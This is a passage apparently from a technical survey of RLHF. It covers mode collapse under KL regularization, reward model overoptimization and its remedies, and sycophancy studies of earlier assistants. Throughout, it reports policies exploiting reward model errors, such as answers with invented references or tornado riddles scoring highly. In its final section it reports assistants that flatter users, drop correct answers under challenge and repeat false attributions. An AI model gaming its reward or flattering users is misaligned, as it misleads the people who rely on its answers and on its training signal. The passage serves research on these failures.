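The preprint says that diversity depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), qualifies this by listing the type of penalty among the factors that jointly determine the optimal policy. It still maintains that both types tend to concentrate probability on one high-reward region under common settings. By contrast, Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call a well-chosen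 divergence "a powerful tool" for building more diverse reasoning models. Both views can hold if the penalty is strong enough, or training short enough, for the gentler treatment of losing responses to matter.

### Changing the reward

Since we can calculate when two responses are equally likely, we can also adjust their rewards to make them so. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks as the anchor z the good response that the reference policy gives most often. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every good response y gets

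new reward = r(z) + β × (log reference(z) − log reference(y))

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference policy. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels reference(y), so all good responses end up with the same probability as the anchor.

With a threshold of 2.0 in the bread example, B is the anchor and keeps its score. At β = 0.25, C's score drops from 3.0 to 2.55, and the optimal policy chooses B and C about half the time each. The bonus shrinks with β, so a very small adjustment is enough when scores are already tied.

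In practice, the developer picks the anchor from each batch of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a 3-billion-parameter model, which they asked to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single number, while many runs with MARA gave both about equally often and still learned the format.

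They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user prompts, with a learned reward model and a threshold set at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. RLOO, the standard method they modified, averaged 3.88 functionally distinct answers per test prompt. MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. MARA's answers also received higher scores from a second reward model not used in training. But the standard errors for the distinct-answer counts were about 0.25, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 before training to about 0.19 with every method, including MARA.

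In drug design, MARA found on average 4 to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than the baseline, but not a wider range of molecular structures. This may be because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual sequences. Ten paraphrases of one good answer together get ten times the probability of a good answer that can be phrased only one way.

MARA also weakens the defense against errors in the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to relaxing the KL penalty selectively for high-reward responses. Even if C scores high because of invented journal references, MARA raises it from 5% to about half of all answers. Replacing the learned reward with an automatic check that accepts only correct answers avoids this problem.

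### Preference collapse

So far, variety has meant giving several good responses, but we might instead want the policy's responses to reflect how people's preferences divide. Suppose 51% of raters prefer a response suggesting coffee to one suggesting tea. The preference-matching policy defined in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) would suggest coffee 51% of the time and tea 49%. More generally, its probability of giving response y is proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is the reward that fits the raters' choices.

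Ordinary training has a different optimum. If the reference policy suggests the two drinks equally often, the optimal policy suggests coffee 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. The reference policy can also distort the result. If it suggests coffee 80% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 does so 81% of the time, even though the raters are almost evenly split. Both distortions can occur without errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

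To find a remedy, they ask what term R, depending only on a response's probability π, a developer could add to the reward to make the preference-matching policy optimal. At the optimum, a small shift of probability between responses must leave the objective unchanged, which requires r + R(π) + π × R′(π) to be the same for every response. Matching requires r = log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

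R(π) + π × R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy. The remedy is therefore to maximize the expected reward plus the entropy, with an entropy weight of exactly 1 and no reference policy.

Dropping the reference policy also removes what kept the text fluent. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so the output was close to gibberish. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if each scored 200 points below a good answer, together they would get far more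 probability than that answer.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to meaningful responses and heavily penalize the others. In effect, this brings back a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that assigns equal probability to all meaningful text. The change reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The divergence measures only agreement with the reward model, so the reduction doesn't establish that the policy matches people's preferences.

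Matching rater preferences is also the wrong goal for factual questions. If 20% of raters prefer a false answer to a true one, a preference-matching policy gives the false answer a quarter as often as the true one. Xiao and colleagues restrict the goal to prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

### Collapse during training

The optimal policy doesn't fully explain the results with random numbers. The numbers 1 and 2 received the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities should have stayed the same as in the reference policy. Yet nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, and it wasn't always the one that was more likely before training.

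A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose 80% of the reference policy's valid answers are 1 and the other 20% are 2. At β = 0.001, a policy that always answers 1 falls short of the optimum by 0.0002 points of reward, and one that always answers 2 falls short by 0.0016. Random fluctuations in training could easily outweigh these differences.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a more systematic cause. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with one adjustable parameter (a logit) for each, and follow its probabilities as gradient ascent increases the average reward. For outcomes i and j,

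rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes have equal, above-average rewards, the more common one gains faster, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

Suppose the policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. When the equations are solved for this case, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 3 to about 24 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. The ratio keeps growing after that, but increasingly slowly, because few wrong answers remain to keep the average reward below 1.

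Maximizing expected reward doesn't always cause collapse among outcomes with equal rewards, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable regardless of the optimization algorithm. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. Under that rule, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, so tied outcomes keep their ratio. A KL penalty changes the objective and gives training a stable endpoint, the optimal policy described earlier. Sinha and colleagues respond that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning.

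Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes no longer get extra reinforcement. In the idealized setting, the policy can then settle at probabilities proportional to the outcomes' rewards. They added this to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average. The modified version estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group.

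The tests used grids where several separate regions offer equally high rewards. On a two-dimensional grid, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version covered all of them and reduced the distance from the target distribution by about 90%. On a four-dimensional grid, the reduction was about 30%.

This remedy would be harder to use with a learned reward model. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but probabilities proportional to reward depend on where zero is. With scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0, the three bread answers would get 9%, 36% and 55%. Adding ten points to every score would not change the preferences they represent, but it would make the shares 30%, 34% and 37%. Counting outcomes is also difficult with free text. If every response in a group has different wording, each counts as equally rare and the scaling has no effect, unless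 the developer can identify responses that give the same answer.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps that a reward model will accept, and they want the errors to stay varied. They prove in an appendix that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy under a KL penalty. This is because the optimal probability of a response y is proportional to reference(y) times exp(r(y)/β), and both factors are positive. They conclude that the model cannot collapse to one response or a few.

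The proof is correct, but the conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. A response that is 2.7 × 10^43 times less likely than its rival still has a nonzero probability, but someone who had drawn a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have fewer than 10^27 samples and would almost certainly never have seen it. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability with or without a penalty, so by this definition even a model that writes the same opening line every time hasn't collapsed. Juneja and colleagues also note that as the weight of the penalty approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

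A more useful measure is the chance that two independent samples are the same. In the bread example, this chance is 46% under the reference policy, 48% under the optimal policy at β = 1, and 76% at β = 0.25. At β = 0.05 it is nearly 100%, although all three answers still have nonzero probability. Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty preserves diversity is reasonable for this prompt at β = 1 but wrong at β = 0.05. If the scores were ten times closer together, β = 0.1 would preserve as much diversity as β = 1 does here, so we can't tell how much diversity a value of β preserves without knowing the reward gaps between good responses.

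## Experiments with a simulated judge on distributional drift

The mathematics shows that optimizing an imperfect reward can make a policy worse, but not when the damage will start. Finding that point takes far more judgments than people can give. One set of best-of-n experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* needed quality scores for 12.5 million answers (12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts). Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours.

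Researchers use a gold reward model in place of humans, both to label the proxy reward model's training data and to judge the optimized policy. Since the same model provides the labels and the final judgments, a gap between proxy and gold reward can't be due to raters changing their minds or to one group of people replacing another.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. A fine-tuned policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the policy's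 gold score. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

Two simple curves describe the results in terms of a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one.

Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The initial policy scores zero, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a measures how much optimization raises the gold score before the proxy's errors matter much, and b measures how quickly those errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to distributional drift. Independent noise in the proxy would lower a.

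The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the peak score, but by the paper's formula that is the distance at the peak.) With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and the gold reward is 1.25. Best-of-n reaches that KL divergence with about 1,400 samples. Going past the peak does little harm at first. The gold reward is still 1.16 with 60,000 samples, and it falls to zero only at about 200 billion.

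The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b × log d, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 and a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 41 and a gold reward of 2.2. Because a/b is in the exponent, a small error in estimating b shifts the predicted peak far. The formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start of training.

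The best-of-n curve is better supported than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the result at 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning form after seeing the data. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy reward under either method.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34 and was still the top pick at 1,000 samples.

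### What moves the peak

With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies gave higher peaks and that the coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b shrank as the proxy grew. Under the formula, even a modest reduction in b delays the peak considerably.

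More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a clearly higher gold reward, so extra training steps couldn't make up for a lack of new examples. Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons might determine its robustness, whatever mix of proxy size and data produced that loss, but they called their evidence for this weak.

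In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

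They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n chooses among responses from the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's gold reward therefore rose to its peak and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence than best-of-n's did. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak.

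### Overoptimization in DPO-type methods

Quality also declines under DPO, even though DPO has no separate proxy whose score can rise as quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. Widening the gap between the preferred and rejected response always lowers DPO's loss. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size, and IPO also narrows it if it grows larger. The paper tested seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

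As β fell and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Many of the runs with a weak constraint peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. Unlike a gold model, GPT-4 judged only the final summaries. People had labeled the training comparisons, so part of the decline could reflect differences between their preferences and GPT-4's.

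The paper's explanation is that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose one rater prefers response A to response B on the bread question, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged response C. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The new policy could give A and B 50% each, or 1% each and C 98%, so nothing in the data prevents probability from moving to C. In a toy version with a single comparison between two sequences, all three methods lowered the probability of both and gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

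A developer would find it hard to notice this from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on comparisons had no visible relation to its win rate. Correcting for length bias, which DPO is known to amplify, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If a response scores highly because of one reward model's quirk, another reward model may not share the quirk. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. The developer can take the mean, take the lowest score (the worst case), or subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. Suppose that five reward models score the bread answers B and C:

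| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (starch) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C, scores differ | 5.0, 4.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, scores agree | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the five reward models give C different scores, the mean still favors C, but the two cautious rules favor B. If all five overrate C equally, none of the rules corrects the error.

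*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Raters often disagree, so the experimenters also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped.

Under best-of-n, ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% above that of the average single proxy with clean labels, and 70 to 75% above it when some labels were flipped. Gold reward did not decline up to 12,500 samples with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline with simple averaging when labels were noisy. Four or five members were enough, and most reasonable penalty weights worked.

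PPO was harder to control. Both cautious rules reduced the decline in gold reward but didn't remove it until the experimenters added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. A single proxy needed β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and the policy then improved much less. So the ensemble let the policy move further from the reference before the gold reward fell.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons labeled by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but diverged on responses selected by optimization. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their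 top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and if each reward model has a different zero point, taking the lowest of five scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

One study compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. In best-of-n summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensembles beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, quality often declined with single reward models and in many cases with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, but rarely with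 separately pretrained ensembles.

Even the most varied ensembles missed some errors because their members made the same mistakes. In the preference data, about 8% of helpful-assistant responses were lists, whether preferred or rejected. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of stating a wrong one. Each individual reward model pushed the policy in the same direction as the ensemble.

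As a possible reason, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, where members trained on the same data place that boundary slightly differently. Far from the training data, where drift takes the policy, all members can extrapolate the same trend and agree on a wrong answer.

Ensembles that use less memory and computation may have even less variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs: sharing one language model among several output layers, using small add-on modules (LoRA) to distinguish the members, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Designs that start from one pretrained model lose the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

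### Keeping the policy near the reward model's data

A different approach is to detect unfamiliar responses directly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, keep the reward model's original language-modeling output alongside its score. They train this output to predict the next token in the responses from the preference data. A token is unsupported if this output gives it zero probability, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token. A language model's output layer never gives exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a small cutoff.

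To check that this method identifies the responses the proxy misjudges, the researchers paired each of a set of responses generated during training with one from the initial policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its test set. It agreed on 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported responses, not far above chance.

The penalty works through PPO's value function, which estimates how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to any continuation that begins with an unsupported token. Once the policy avoids such tokens, the values of other tokens are the same as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by comparison, discourages every departure from the reference policy, even toward responses the reward model can score accurately.

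The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With the new method, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxies and ended higher than with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on proxy reward, or either of two ensemble rules. With most of these alternatives, the gold reward showed the usual pattern of rising and then falling. In the runs where it fell, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose steeply, while with the new method that number stayed low.

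Dai and colleagues prove that their method steadily improves the policy until it reaches the supported policy that the proxy scores highest. If the proxy overrates something common in its training data, such as a flattering opening line, every token of it is supported and the penalty has no effect. The method also can't help much with prompts unlike any in the preference data, because they may have no supported response.

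### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move and adapt the reward model to it, without collecting new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

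[policy(y₁) / reference(y₁)] × [policy(y₂) / reference(y₂)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. If the current policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write one of them and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 10. With unlimited comparisons, the retrained reward model would be as accurate on the current policy's responses as if people had labeled those responses. With limited data, a few comparisons can have enormous weights and dominate the result.

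In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 10 into 1.002 and a weight of a trillion into 1.03. Weights for long responses can be more extreme because they multiply per-token ratios over the whole response, but most comparisons probably still count about equally.

After each retraining, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In the main summarization test, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a 1-billion-parameter policy, three rounds of training raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% for PPO to 73.6%. The gain was 9 points for a different 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same task, and only about 3 points for both policies on chatbot prompts. A separate run with the 1-billion-parameter policy tested parts of the method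 on their own:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for most of the improvement. Retraining the reward model adds another 1 to 4 points, depending on the rows compared. These are single runs, and in the main test PPO and the full method each varied by about 2 to 3 points between random seeds. Since the flattened weights change so little, part of the remaining gain may come simply from having a second reward model whose errors differ from those the policy has already exploited. Ackermann and colleagues showed, however, that just weakening the ordinary KL penalty doesn't give the same benefit.

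### Updating the reward model during training

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes a response. They found that responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than those with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. The hidden states also change as training changes the policy, so they carry information about drift that the text alone may not.

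R2M adds a small attention module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's summary of the response. The hidden states have little influence at first and more as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to a prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and trains the attention module and the final scoring layer on them. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which limits the computation needed. Late in training, responses to the same prompt become so alike that their scores nearly coincide, so a second term in the loss widens the differences between those scores.

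R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2% with RLOO, the reinforcement learning method that GX-Chen and colleagues modified. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a policy's answers with a baseline's. The policy's answers also became slightly shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

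The hidden states seem to matter. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, worse than leaving the reward model alone. The updates are also necessary, since adding hidden states to a reward model that hadn't learned to use them gave 27.4%.

It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimization. The main results are win rates at the end of training, with no gold reward to show whether quality had peaked earlier. R2M's policies moved further from the reference and earned more reward from their own updated reward model, but overoptimized policies do that too. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from a public dataset rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is more reassuring but only indirect evidence, because the responses in those comparisons weren't selected by optimizing against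 the reward model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also update the reward model on the policy's new responses, but without using hidden states. They add an output that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score well above this prediction become positive examples, and those well below it become negative ones. The method discards responses close to the average early in training and keeps more of them later. The method raised the reward model's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. For policies trained with the improved reward model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat answers.

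Both methods take their labels from the reward model's scores, which limits the errors they can correct. If the reward model gives 3.0 to a bread answer with invented references and 2.0 to an honest one, the answer with invented references becomes the positive example and the update strengthens the mistake. Wang and colleagues describe the policy as searching for responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses. This search helps when the reward model is inconsistent or uncertain, because the update can make its scores for similar responses more consistent. The update can't correct an error that the reward model makes confidently and consistently.

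### Collecting fresh labels

New comparisons of the current policy's responses would supply the missing information. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by calculation. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is

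gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Fresh labels therefore add b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 with a single round, and covering the same distance in four rounds raises it to 4.3. Fresh labels offset only the losses captured by b, so if a is low because the labels are noisy, it stays low.

The formula can't hold for large k, because it predicts a gold reward of about 10 for a hundred rounds over the same distance, and the prediction rises without limit as rounds are added. Part of the problem is the infinite slope at d = 0, which makes the formula overestimate the progress possible in very short rounds. Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds and leave finding that number to later work. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also leaves open whether ensembles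 would still help a developer who regularly collects new labels.

### What a simulated judge can't show about people

Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out a second source of overoptimization in real training, the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Their riddle shows how large an error this can miss. Given 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer saying that potholes let water in and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge", so the averaged curves count that choice as an improvement.

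A simulated judge can also resemble the proxy too closely. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. Under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did. A proxy and judge trained on the same data may share errors, and a policy that exploits those errors looks better than it is. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for their gold and proxy models, and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to people.

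The policies in the gold-model experiments were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

Finally, human raters' mistakes differ from the ones these experiments simulate. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' study is always consistent, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's. Flipping 25% of the labels at random reproduces the amount of disagreement among raters but not its pattern. Random flips favor no particular kind of answer, so a reward model with enough data can largely average them out. But if a quarter of the raters wrongly believe that bread stays fresh longer in the fridge, their errors all favor the same answer, and every reward model in an ensemble will learn from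 them.

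## Preference data and training experiments on sycophancy

To learn what happens when many raters share a bias, researchers need people's actual choices, a reward model trained on them, and a policy optimized against that reward model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied all three at Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), with access to the reward model behind the Claude 2 assistant.

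### Four tests of five assistants

They first measured the behavior in five assistants of the time: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

In the feedback test, a user asked for comments on a math solution, an argument or a poem, sometimes adding a remark such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive than those the assistant gave without the remark. The assistants' comments were more positive when users said they liked or had written the work, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

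Shapira and colleagues later reused the prompts from the next two tests. When the user challenged an answer, the assistants sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected.

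The fourth test used 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. The user credited a poem to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, which Sharma and colleagues call mimicry.

Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the scores are out of date. They did show that sycophancy occurred in ordinary writing tasks and in three companies' products. But all five assistants had been through pretraining, fine-tuning and training on human feedback, so their behavior alone can't show which stage caused the sycophancy.

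### What raters' choices reward

Sharma and colleagues studied what human raters favor using 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression using these labels correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

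With the other features held equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

An effect of 6 points can matter when a policy is strongly optimized. In the earlier fridge example, raters chose agreement only 55% of the time, yet this was enough to make such a policy much more sycophantic.

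However, the regression doesn't show that raters have as strong a preference for responses that endorse false beliefs. Its agreement feature also counts agreement with users who are right, and a response that endorses a false belief loses the advantage of being truthful. The net effect depends on whether raters care more about agreement or truthfulness when the two conflict.

### Agreement against correction

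Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built on common false beliefs, and from a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2 considered it more likely to be true. In each prompt the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and there were three kinds of response:

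- a bare correction, written by a person
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a persuasive endorsement of the misconception, chosen by a reward model from 4,096 samples

The Claude 2 reward model scored a response endorsing the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of this may be a preference for detail and polish, which the bare correction lacked. A correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison, and the model usually scored it above the endorsement. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the model still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

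Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each explained correction with its paired endorsement. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers hadn't written the prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst, in which the rater is the user who holds the false belief.

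### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model that sometimes scores an endorsement of a misconception above a correction can still make a policy more truthful, if it scores the correction higher more often. When Sharma and colleagues prompted a version of Claude 1.3 to respond sycophantically to the misconceptions and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among its responses, sycophancy fell overall.

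The reward model did much worse on the hardest misconceptions. With 4,096 samples, about 75% of the responses it selected were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an oracle that always prefers a truthful response. The oracle fails only when no sample is truthful, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model selected a sycophantic one.

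The researchers also ran best-of-n, with up to 32 samples, on three of the original tests without asking for sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy rose with n, but the policy became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution (mimicry). Both feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

Mimicry therefore fell under one method and rose under the other, although both used the same reward model. The starting policies and prompts differed, and a reward model's effect on sycophancy depends on both.

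Claude 2 was also sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed. They add that a reward model with a strong preference against sycophancy should have removed the behavior during training, but the one used here did not.

### Wrong answers that look right

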